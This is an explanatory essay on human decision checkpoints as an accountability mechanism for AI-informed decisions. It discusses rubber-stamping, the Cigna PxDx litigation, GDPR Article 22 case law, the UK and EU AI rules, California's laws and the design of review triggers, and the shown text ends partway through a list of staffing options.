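# Human Decision Checkpoints as an Accountability Mechanism for AI-Informed Decisions

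## The difference between approving and deciding

A human decision checkpoint is a fixed point in a process that no case can pass until a named person has made and recorded a decision. Organisations promise something like this for AI-informed decisions, which are decisions that have real consequences for someone and use an AI system's output as one of the inputs. For example, a welfare agency stops a payment after software flags a claim, a bank refuses a loan because of a machine-generated score, or a hospital acts on a diagnosis suggested by an AI system. The decider is the person who makes the decision at the checkpoint and answers for it afterwards.

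The better-known phrase "human in the loop" commits an organisation to much less than a decision checkpoint does. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, note that people use it both for humans who supervise the building of an AI system, such as its training, and for humans who monitor the system in operation and step in before an error does damage. Checkpoints belong to the second sense, but even there the phrase doesn't specify who the human is. Dinstein and Kim ask whether it means someone who understands the business process, someone who knows where the tool fails, someone with the authority to override it (to make a final decision that differs from the AI's recommendation), or only someone who watches and reports. In FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, the attorney Arthur Sidney argues that a reviewer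 can satisfy the requirement on paper while lacking the information, expertise, time or institutional backing to challenge the system.

### One payment, two screens

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a welfare agency uses an AI system to compare benefit claims with employers' wage records. The system flags a claimant whose earnings last month appear to be well over the limit.

In the first version, a benefits officer opens the next item in the queue and sees the claimant's name, a risk score and the question "Suspend payment: approve or reject?" The officer clicks one of two buttons, and the next item appears.

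In the second version, the same flag brings up the file, with the claim form, a year of wage records and the earlier correspondence. The officer must choose whether to continue the payment, suspend it or ask the claimant for documents, using the agency's written criteria. The officer then writes the reasons and signs.

Now suppose the high figure is a single payment of four months' arrears, which the system has treated as one month's pay. The first screen would not show this. In the file, the figure is a clear jump after months of small, steady wages, and an officer who cannot explain it can ask for a payslip. The first screen has no option for an officer who is unsure. "Reject" there means the payment should continue, so an officer who suspects an error but cannot show one must either overrule the system on weak evidence or approve the suspension. Most people in a hurry will approve it,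 and the claimant's rent will go unpaid during the appeal.

The first officer's task is approval, which means accepting or rejecting one proposed outcome rather than choosing among several. Adding buttons does not by itself turn approval into a decision. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes a hypothetical AI system that handles students' requests for support. It categorises each message, sets a priority, drafts a reply and picks the service that should deal with it. A member of staff then sees a summary and can approve, edit or refer. But the software has already selected which facts count as relevant and presented one action as the default, so it has made much of the decision before the reviewer starts. The workflow also pushes reviewers towards approval if approving takes one click and rejecting takes several steps or a written justification. This is why the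 second benefits officer has to give reasons for whichever of the three outcomes they choose, including the one the system recommended.

Neither screen guarantees that the officer will review the case carefully. A conscientious officer using the first version might look up the file in another system, and a tired one using the second might pick "suspend" and paste in a stock sentence. But the second design changes what the officer must do to get past the checkpoint, and it leaves a record that another person can check.

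### Rubber-stamping and automation bias

Approval is a task that a person can do well. Rubber-stamping is approving a case without really examining it. Automation bias is the psychological tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of searching and judging for oneself. People often confuse these, but rubber-stamping and automation bias can occur separately. An official who has no faith in the software may rubber-stamp its output because two hundred cases are waiting. Another may read every page of a file and still give the software's answer more weight than the evidence supports.

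The distinction matters for the remedy, because more time per case would help the first official but might do little for the second. Nicolas Spatola, a social psychologist, discusses both problems in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), warning that policymakers may mistake human presence for human judgement. He asks whether agencies want officials to interpret a system's outputs or merely to ratify them, and argues that when time is scarce and officials have productivity targets, going along with the system becomes a rational habit. Questioning it takes effort every time and rarely benefits the official. Experiments on automation bias support this to varying degrees, and the results depend heavily on what people see and when. If Spatola is right about the office, though, telling officials to be more vigilant will achieve little while the targets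 stay as they are.

### Cigna's medical directors

The best-documented dispute about rubber-stamping at scale concerns Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. In March 2023, ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum used internal records and interviews with former employees to describe how the company's doctors denied claims. In a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", software compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it medically necessary. Cigna pays if the codes match. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna to review claims, to sign off on a denial. Cigna includes this step because insurance laws and regulations in many states require a physician to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds.

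ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or roughly 100 hours in total. A single medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who put the time for a batch of 50 at ten seconds. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team developed the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed the PxDx claims. He defended the system, saying that it inexpensively identified claims Cigna had a right to deny and that reviewing each one manually would have meant hiring many more doctors.

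One of the denials was for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on the grounds that his records showed no earlier deficiency, though a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the blood test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

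Cigna disputes this account. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple software, neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm, which it used for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. The review takes place after treatment, so the company says that no patient goes without care because of it and that patients who used in-network doctors should not receive a bill. On an undated page, Cigna adds that 94% of the claims subject to the process are paid automatically, that medical directors review the mismatches and that treating doctors can resubmit with a corrected code. The trade publication Becker's, in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, also relayed Cigna's statement that a physician individually reviews each mismatched claim, with no more than 50 sent at a time.

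Some of this is persuasive. A refused bill for a vitamin test does less harm than a refused operation, and a table of matching codes is much simpler than a modern AI model, so PxDx is strictly a case about automation. But a doctor who signs what the table produces is in much the same position as the benefits officer at the first screen, and the output of a more sophisticated system would, if anything, be harder to check. The 94% figure covers claims that no doctor needs to look at, so it isn't evidence of how carefully doctors looked at the rest.

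Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), let part of the case go forward. The patients alleged that their health plans promised a medical director's determination of medical necessity, and Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because doctors used the system. The court held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan. It added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request, as the patients alleged, could not even oversee the algorithm. At that stage a court takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the ruling settles only what would follow if they are. The court also dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits and found, on Cigna's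 evidence, that three of the six plaintiffs had never had a claim go through PxDx.

In its formal answer about a month later, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm, but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. Both sides then set out their positions in a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). The patients' lawyers wrote of "superficial rubber-stamping". Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and wrote that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim, and "could approve the denial" if they agreed that the service was unnecessary. So even by Cigna's account, the doctors' task was to approve a single proposed outcome. The parties disagree about whether this involved any real examination.

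No court had answered that by late August 2026. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed one more plaintiff, leaving two. By 24 August, when the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the patients' brief on whether the case can proceed as a class action. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second proposed class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

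### What a signature leaves out

Van Terheyden's denial letter carried a doctor's signature. On paper, then, somebody was accountable for it.

Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), shows how little this amounts to. Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, was writing about European government, where he thought the word had come to be used loosely for good intentions. He narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament or even a journalist. For the benefits officer, it might be a team leader or an appeal tribunal.

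Account-giving in this sense usually has three stages. First, the actor tells the forum what he or she did and why. The forum then questions the actor about whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and a negative judgement may lead to a fine, a disciplinary measure, a reversal of the decision or just damaging publicity.

Scholars have argued over whether the definition of accountability should include possible consequences, since reporting, justifying and debating could be enough on their own. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction, even one that nobody ever imposes, separates being held to account from providing information without commitment. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen obtain redress without formal power to punish, and because forums sometimes give rewards. He also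 distinguishes accountability from transparency, since an agency can publish everything it does without any particular body being obliged to read it.

A signature identifies whom the forum should question, which completes only part of the first stage. Suppose the tribunal calls the officer from the first screen and asks why the payment stopped. The officer clicked "approve" months ago, among hundreds of other cases, and can only reply that the system recommended it. That reply accounts for the system's output but not for the officer's own conduct, so the tribunal has nothing to test by questioning. It can blame the officer for an error that nothing on the screen revealed, or let the matter drop. The officer from the second screen has written that wages jumped in one month, that the file held no payslip and that the claimant should send one. The tribunal can question those reasons, for example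 by asking why the officer didn't phone the employer instead, or whether the agency's criteria called for a suspension at that point.

Giving good reasons completes only the first stage. Someone with the standing to ask questions and the power to act on the answers must also read those reasons. Van Terheyden's successful appeal is a partial example. The outside reviewer used the patient's medical record to judge whether the test was necessary, rather than asking the doctor who signed the denial to explain it.

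### The working parts

PxDx had a rule for sending claims to a doctor and a doctor's name on the letter, but a checkpoint that can support all three of Bovens's stages has six parts. The trigger is the rule that determines which cases stop for a person and which run automatically. The named decider is the one person who must choose, with enough authority, time and knowledge to choose differently from the system. The order of information determines what the decider sees first, and especially whether they see the AI's recommendation before or after forming their own view of the case. The decision record contains the evidence seen, the alternatives, the criteria, the reasons and any dissent, with a name and a time. Dissent is an objection to the decision that someone other than the decider records before it takes effect. The audit is a later check on whether deciders really examine their cases,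 for instance by covertly including some where the AI's recommendation is known to be wrong.

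## When the law counts a person as having decided

In the Cigna case, the court relied on the wording of a health plan to decide whether a doctor who pushes a button has made a determination. Most people affected by an AI-informed decision have no such promise and depend on general rules, the oldest of which come from data protection law. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Luis Rijo, 2026) traces these to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing a decision that assessed someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. A 1995 EU directive turned the idea into a general right, which is now in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force across the EU since May 2018.

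### The word "solely" in Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal effect on someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The recitals' examples of the second kind are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. An organisation may take such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own point of view and contest the outcome.

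An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, according to 2017 guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU data protection authorities. Human oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and it should come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The Working Party thus rejected a literal reading of "solely", under which one click by an employee would take a decision outside the article. The guidelines don't bind courts, but the European Data Protection Board, the Working Party's successor, endorsed them in 2018.

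In the benefits example, the officer at the first screen has formal authority because they can click "reject". But the screen shows only a name and a risk score, which isn't enough for anyone to consider all the relevant data. The agency would struggle to show that the suspension was not solely automated. The second officer has the file open and written criteria to apply, so that decision would almost certainly fall outside Article 22.

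Proper human review can leave the claimant with fewer rights. The GDPR's guarantee of "meaningful information about the logic involved" applies to automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If the organisation considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it must put that claim to the competent authority or court rather than simply refuse to answer. A claimant whose case an officer has properly examined has a weaker claim to learn how the software produced its score, even if the score started the process.

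Organisations therefore benefit from saying that a reviewer makes the decision, whether or not that is true. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing about an earlier version of the UK rules, notes that this is why many AI systems produce recommendations rather than decisions.

### When the score is the decision

Adding a human at the last step may not help if an earlier step has already determined the outcome. The Court of Justice considered this problem in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit-information agency (C-634/21). SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and supplies the result to lenders. After a bank turned down an applicant, she asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA said that it only produced a number and that the bank made the decision.

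The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to seek an explanation from a bank that did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score, while SCHUFA would owe her nothing under the rules on automated decisions.

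The judgment treats the relationship between scores and outcomes as evidence. If a bank's refusals follow low scores almost without exception, having a trained loan officer with full authority to approve loans does not protect the scoring agency. The Court gave no percentage at which a recipient starts to "draw strongly" on a score. The phrase also does not distinguish a bank whose officers accept every score without scrutiny from one whose officers study each file and usually agree with an accurate score, and the two banks could have identical figures.

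### Uber's reviewers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal judged a case in which employees did take part. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers whom it suspected of fraud, and the drivers argued that software had in effect dismissed them. Uber replied that members of its risk team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court disagreed on 4 April 2023. It found that Uber had failed to show that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied.

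The appeal court expected Uber to show what its risk team had done, which drivers could not see for themselves. A company in that position needs to show that its employees considered the decision, and a log showing that an employee closed the ticket is weak evidence of that.

A much larger Uber case, decided in August 2026, concerned driver deactivations in which the Dutch Data Protection Authority found a "complete absence of human intervention." *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, describes how Uber temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud, and deactivated drivers with low customer ratings either temporarily or permanently. The case began in 2020 with a complaint from a French human rights association on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands,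 and it fined the company €824.99 million.

Uber disputes the finding. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reported for Reuters that the company would appeal and that, according to a spokesperson, its policies include human reviews. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that, according to the authority, Uber has since stopped the conduct. It also notes that the GDPR does not forbid scoring or deactivating drivers. The fine would be the second-largest so far under the GDPR, but it gives less guidance than the 2023 ruling on how much a reviewer must do, because the authority found no reviewer.

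### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now take significant decisions automatically in most cases, as long as they provide safeguards. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, calls the change a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

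Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Whoever applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, which means the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Under Article 22C, the organisation must tell people about a solely automated decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets a government minister specify by regulation that certain kinds of case do, or do not, count as having meaningful human involvement, so a future minister could settle a disputed category of cases without a new Act.

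Sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018* set out a parallel scheme for the police and other law enforcement bodies, but only adverse effects count. A body can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided that it reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with a person meaningfully involved. The human decision then isn't a checkpoint, because it comes after the automated one has taken effect, though the delay may be a sensible concession to secrecy.

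The statute leaves "meaningful" undefined, so the ICO's interpretation is important. The regulator issued draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, on 31 March 2026. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the draft says that involvement must be active rather than tokenistic, and that the reviewer should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Earlier ICO guidance on AI had already asked for reviewers with the authority to go against a recommendation. In the draft, the ICO also reasons that the people who built the system do not supply the human involvement, because they finish their work before any real case arrives and so cannot directly influence the outcome of a particular one.

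The ICO's guidance on what counts as a "decision" is harder to apply. It is broad but excludes systems that only apply a rule a human has already set, such as one that accepts or declines payment cards by type. A British insurer with software like Cigna's PxDx might argue that its list of codes is such a rule, although refusing to pay for someone's treatment seems very different from refusing a particular card.

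Recruitment provides some evidence of how organisations get the test wrong. Alongside the draft, the ICO published a report on automated recruitment, based on voluntary discussions with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Many described their tools as decision support, but the ICO's evidence suggested that the tools were often making decisions with significant effects on candidates, without meaningful human involvement. Because these employers were willing to talk to the regulator, they probably aren't a representative sample, and practice among employers generally could be worse. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (May 2026) also notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

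The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, and the final version had not appeared by mid-November. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still lists the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice is to follow. Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026) describes a call for evidence that will inform the code and includes logging among its themes.

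An organisation may owe people a proper review even when the automated-decision rules don't apply. LOTI, a body that helps London's boroughs with technology, wrote *Humans in the lead* (2026) with the law firm Shoosmiths before the new articles took effect. The report distinguishes between human review as a factor in determining whether a decision was solely automated and human review as a compliance task in its own right. For both, it recommends review that is "timely, meaningful, and competent".

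### Advice from a machine and the duty to inquire

Once an official is meaningfully involved, the Article 22C safeguards no longer apply, however strongly the AI system influenced the result. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2 December 2026), a post on the UK Constitutional Law Association's blog, Samiul Huq argues that public authorities in that situation still have an older, common-law duty to take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know before deciding.

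The rule comes from a judgment, reported in 1977, on a dispute over schools in Tameside, in the north of England. The local council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. After an election, the council's new majority decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils in the little time left before the school year. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State thought the council was behaving unreasonably and directed it to carry out the original plan.

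Lord Diplock, one of the judges in the House of Lords, first asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself. That question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead at all, not whether the selection would be satisfactory. Lord Diplock then asked whether the minister had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. He concluded that the minister had not, because the minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

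Huq argues that an official who acts on an AI recommendation can fail in the same way. The reliability of a machine-learning system depends on its training data, its design and how well it was tested, and none of that appears in the claimant's file. He therefore thinks that when the system materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry must cover whether the system is suitable and reliable for the job, as well as the facts of the case. How far the inquiry must go depends on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the output. *AI in local decision-making*, a briefing by the law firm Browne Jacobson, applies the same duty to the data used by a council's tool. It warns that an authority that can't explain where key inputs came from may have trouble defending how it used them.

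The obvious weakness is how much freedom the courts give authorities. In the *Plantagenet Alliance* case of 2014, which concerned the reburial of Richard III, the court explained that the authority decides what to ask and how far to pursue it. A judge will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient, not merely because another question would have been sensible. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is adequate for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at stake.

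Huq would keep the standard as it is. He argues that the information an authority needs depends on the circumstances, so when it relies heavily on a recommendation, evidence about the system can become central to a rational decision. He also cites *Balajigari*, a 2019 immigration case in which the Court of Appeal reaffirmed that the wider an authority's discretion, the more it needs the relevant information. His argument seems right as far as it goes, and it has the advantage of asking judges to take a modest step instead of adopting a new test. But the duty falls on the authority as a whole, so a welfare agency could presumably meet it by commissioning one good evaluation of its flagging software and letting every officer rely on that evaluation, even if none of them looked hard at an individual flag.

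### The EU AI Act: preparing someone to decide

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on organisations before a decision is made, whereas the data protection rules are mostly used afterwards to judge whether a person was really involved. The Act's oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including specified uses in hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits. They divide the duties between the provider, which puts a system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

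Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names, and to decide in any particular situation to "disregard, override or reverse the output". Under the Commission's *Article 26* text, deployers must assign oversight to individuals with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support.

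All of this concerns what the overseer is able to do. A welfare agency could put a well-trained official with full powers at the first screen, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 explicitly requires the official to open the file before clicking. It is unsettled how an inspector would detect whether the official had opened it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. The agency would pass a checklist even if the official never opened the file. Under the amended Act, the Commission's guidelines must cover both articles, and they may narrow the choice of tests.

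The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, attributes this rule to the serious consequences of an incorrect match. The recital allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. "Separately" suggests that each person should check the match independently, but Article 14 does not specify whether the second may see the first one's answer.

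For these systems, the European Commission's *Article 12* text also requires logs to record when each use started and ended, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified it. A court could therefore find out which two people confirmed a false match, but the logs don't have to record what either of them saw in the images or why they were satisfied.

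The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception, because authorities in these areas perhaps have the most use for the technology, and their mistakes can lead to someone being detained.

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The final text, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, contains these dates:

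- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices.
- 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already in use before the rules started to apply.

Articles 14 and 26 never apply to an older private-sector system unless its design changes significantly after the relevant date. A welfare agency that installs flagging software in the autumn of 2027 may have almost three years before they apply to it, if it does not change the design.

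The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 12, 14 and 26 unchanged but softened Article 4, on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's note, points out that the more specific competence and training requirements in Article 26 survive. A record of course attendance is therefore unlikely to be enough to show that the people who oversee high-risk systems meet those requirements.

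### California's two rules

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22, but California has gone further than most states. In July 2025, California's privacy regulator finalised rules on "automated decisionmaking technology", with duties that apply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Whether technology does so depends on human involvement, which requires a person to know how to interpret and use the system's output, to review and analyse that output together with any other information relevant to the decision, and to have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

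The middle part sets this definition apart from the AI Act because it requires the person to do something in the case, not just to be trained and empowered to do it. The officer at the first benefits screen would fail this requirement, because the screen shows no other information to analyse. The requirement is also more precise than "meaningful", although a company could still argue about how much analysis is enough.

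California's other rule applies to health insurers and addresses facts similar to those in the Cigna dispute. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an AI system, algorithm or "other software tool" may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances.

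Cigna's argument that PxDx is not an algorithm would matter little under the law, which covers any software tool. A reviewer who checked only the claim and the coverage policy, as Cigna says its medical directors did, could hardly say they had considered the patient's history. The law would not have decided the lawsuit, because it came after the 2022 denials and binds only the insurers and health plans that California regulates.

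The part of the Health and Safety Code that SB 1120 amended already went further than most AI rules. When a health plan denies care, it must explain its reasons, describe the criteria it used and, for a finding on medical necessity, give the clinical reasons. Its written notice to the treating doctor must include the name and telephone number of the professional responsible for the decision, so the doctor can call that person. This requirement predates the current wave of AI by many years.

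### What the rules ask for

The table compares each rule with the features of a checkpoint. "Yes" means the rule, or the official guidance on it, calls for the feature. The UK entries combine the 2026 draft with the ICO's earlier guidance.

| Rule | Authority | Competence | Named person | Recorded reasons | Alternatives | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
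| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| *Tameside* duty | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the log | No | No | No |
| California, automated decision rules | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| California, medical-necessity denials | Yes | Yes | Yes, to the treating doctor | Yes, with criteria | No | No |

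*Tameside* scores nothing because it concerns the information behind a decision and has little to do with the person who takes it. Some of the other blanks are less serious than they look. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by many high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, though an organisation could wait to write that explanation until somebody asks. Administrative law also often requires public bodies to give reasons, and courts tend to be suspicious of reasons that appear only after a challenge.

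No rule in the table requires the decider to choose among alternatives. Article 14 comes nearest with its power to override, but a person with that power may still be shown only one proposal to accept or reject. The rules don't require a record of dissent either. The second verifier of a biometric match can block action by declining to confirm it, but Article 12 does not require the log to show that the two people disagreed. The rules require names or reasons only where lawmakers had a particular harm in mind, a false match or a refused treatment. An organisation can therefore satisfy most of this law with a trained reviewer who has the power to refuse and looks at the relevant material but writes nothing down.

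## Which decisions stop for a person, and how many one person can take

A person needs minutes to examine a case properly, and an AI system can produce thousands of cases a day. An organisation that wants real human decisions at its checkpoint therefore usually has to let most cases pass without stopping. Whoever writes the trigger, the rule that determines which cases stop, also decides who gets a human decision.

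### Setting the trigger

Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, Canadian federal institutions assign each automated system to one of four impact levels. These range from Level I, for decisions with little or no impact, usually brief and reversible, to Level IV, for decisions with very high impact, often irreversible and perpetual. In the directive's 2023 version, systems at Levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to strengthen senior-level accountability, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

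The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets the level with a questionnaire. The May 2026 version has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, and Level III starts at 51% of the total. The questions on impact cover rights, health, economic interests, reversibility and duration, but are worth only 52 points, fewer than the 55 for data. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question would get just 31% of the total from those answers, which is Level II. In practice it would score some points on other questions, though perhaps not enough to reach Level III.

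Two scoring rules also lower levels. Officials who don't know an answer must select the lowest-scoring option, so an unknown risk is scored as if it were absent. A project that earns at least 80% of the available points for mitigation, such as consultation and audit trails, has its risk score reduced by 15%. That reduction would take a system with 92 risk points (54%, Level III) to about 78 (46%, Level II), and a human would no longer need to make the final decision.

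Canada's levels apply to whole systems, but cases within one system differ. Severity, reversibility and effects on rights determine how much harm a wrong decision does. The system's uncertainty and the novelty of the case help indicate how likely the system is to be wrong. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives an example from clinical trials, where an AI system processes reports of non-serious side effects by itself. It passes a report to a person if the coding is inconsistent, the event might be serious or the system cannot interpret what happened.

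Uncertainty is a weak trigger by itself, because a system can report high confidence when it is wrong. The software that misread the arrears payment in the benefits example would probably have done so, because the resulting figure was far over the limit. A novelty trigger would be more likely to stop that case, because such a large payment was unusual for that claimant.

One rough way to combine these criteria is to stop a case when *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *c*. Here *p* is the probability that the AI's recommendation is wrong, *r* the probability that a reviewer would catch the error, *H* the harm the error would do and *c* the cost of the review. Suppose a wrong suspension costs a claimant £600, 2% of suspensions are wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors. A review then prevents £6 of harm on average, slightly more than the £5 cost of 12 minutes of an officer's time at £25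 an hour. If tired reviewers catch only one error in ten, the figure falls to £1.20. A trigger that stops too many cases can tire reviewers and so make every review less valuable. Some harms, such as losing a home or being detained, should not be priced this way, and cases that risk them should always stop.

The trigger also needs a rule for when nobody answers. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, gives a worked example in which software holds any purchase order above €50,000 until a designated person approves, denies or modifies it. If nobody answers within 600 seconds, the software denies the order. Denying a purchase usually means delaying it, but for a welfare payment the safer default is to keep paying. A fixed threshold is easy to audit but also easy to evade by splitting one large order into two.

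### Choices made before the case arrives

Other people have already made much of the decision by the time a flagged claim reaches an officer. They chose which wage database to use, which claimants to check against it and how large a discrepancy raises a flag. If an analyst lowers that threshold from £200 a month to £100, many more people may face suspension even though no decider considered the change. The officer also never sees errors in claims that the system doesn't flag, including those of people whom the agency underpays.

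The arrears error began with a choice of this kind, the assumption that each payment covers one month. An officer who spots the problem helps one claimant, but the person responsible for the assumption could correct it for everyone.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, apply this reasoning to companies that build advanced AI. They argue that releasing a model is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, so the record must also cover earlier ones that made the release inevitable, such as which evaluations the company ran and which incidents it classed as minor. Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* similarly includes systems that support a decision at any point in the process, even if an officer makes the final decision. Under the 2023 directive, a Level III system also needs approval from the head of the department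 before it operates, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board.

An agency can apply the same idea to smaller changes by requiring a named person to decide on any new threshold, data source or selection rule before it takes effect. Such changes are rare compared with individual claims, so that person can spend a day on one if necessary.

### Thirty-six seconds a case

Suppose the welfare agency's system produces 3,000 cases a day, and the agency has five deciders with six hours each for casework. If they review everything, their combined 30 hours allow 36 seconds per case. That is thirty times what Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on a claim, but too little to read a year of wage records and write down reasons. If a proper decision takes 12 minutes, the five can make 150 a day, which is 5% of the cases.

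If a trigger stops 160 cases a day and reviewers can decide only 150, then 200 people are waiting after twenty working days. Managers will then be tempted to shorten the reviews or raise the threshold. Raising the threshold may be sensible, but it takes human review away from some claimants, so a named person should make that decision openly and give reasons.

The agency has three broad ways to deal with the shortage:

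- **Hire more people.** Deciding all 3,000 cases at 12 minutes each takes 600 hours a day, or 100 deciders. Every claimant then has a decider who can explain the outcome. This may be worth paying for when each case could cost someone their liberty or health, but few agencies will multiply their staff by twenty to check small adjustments to benefits.
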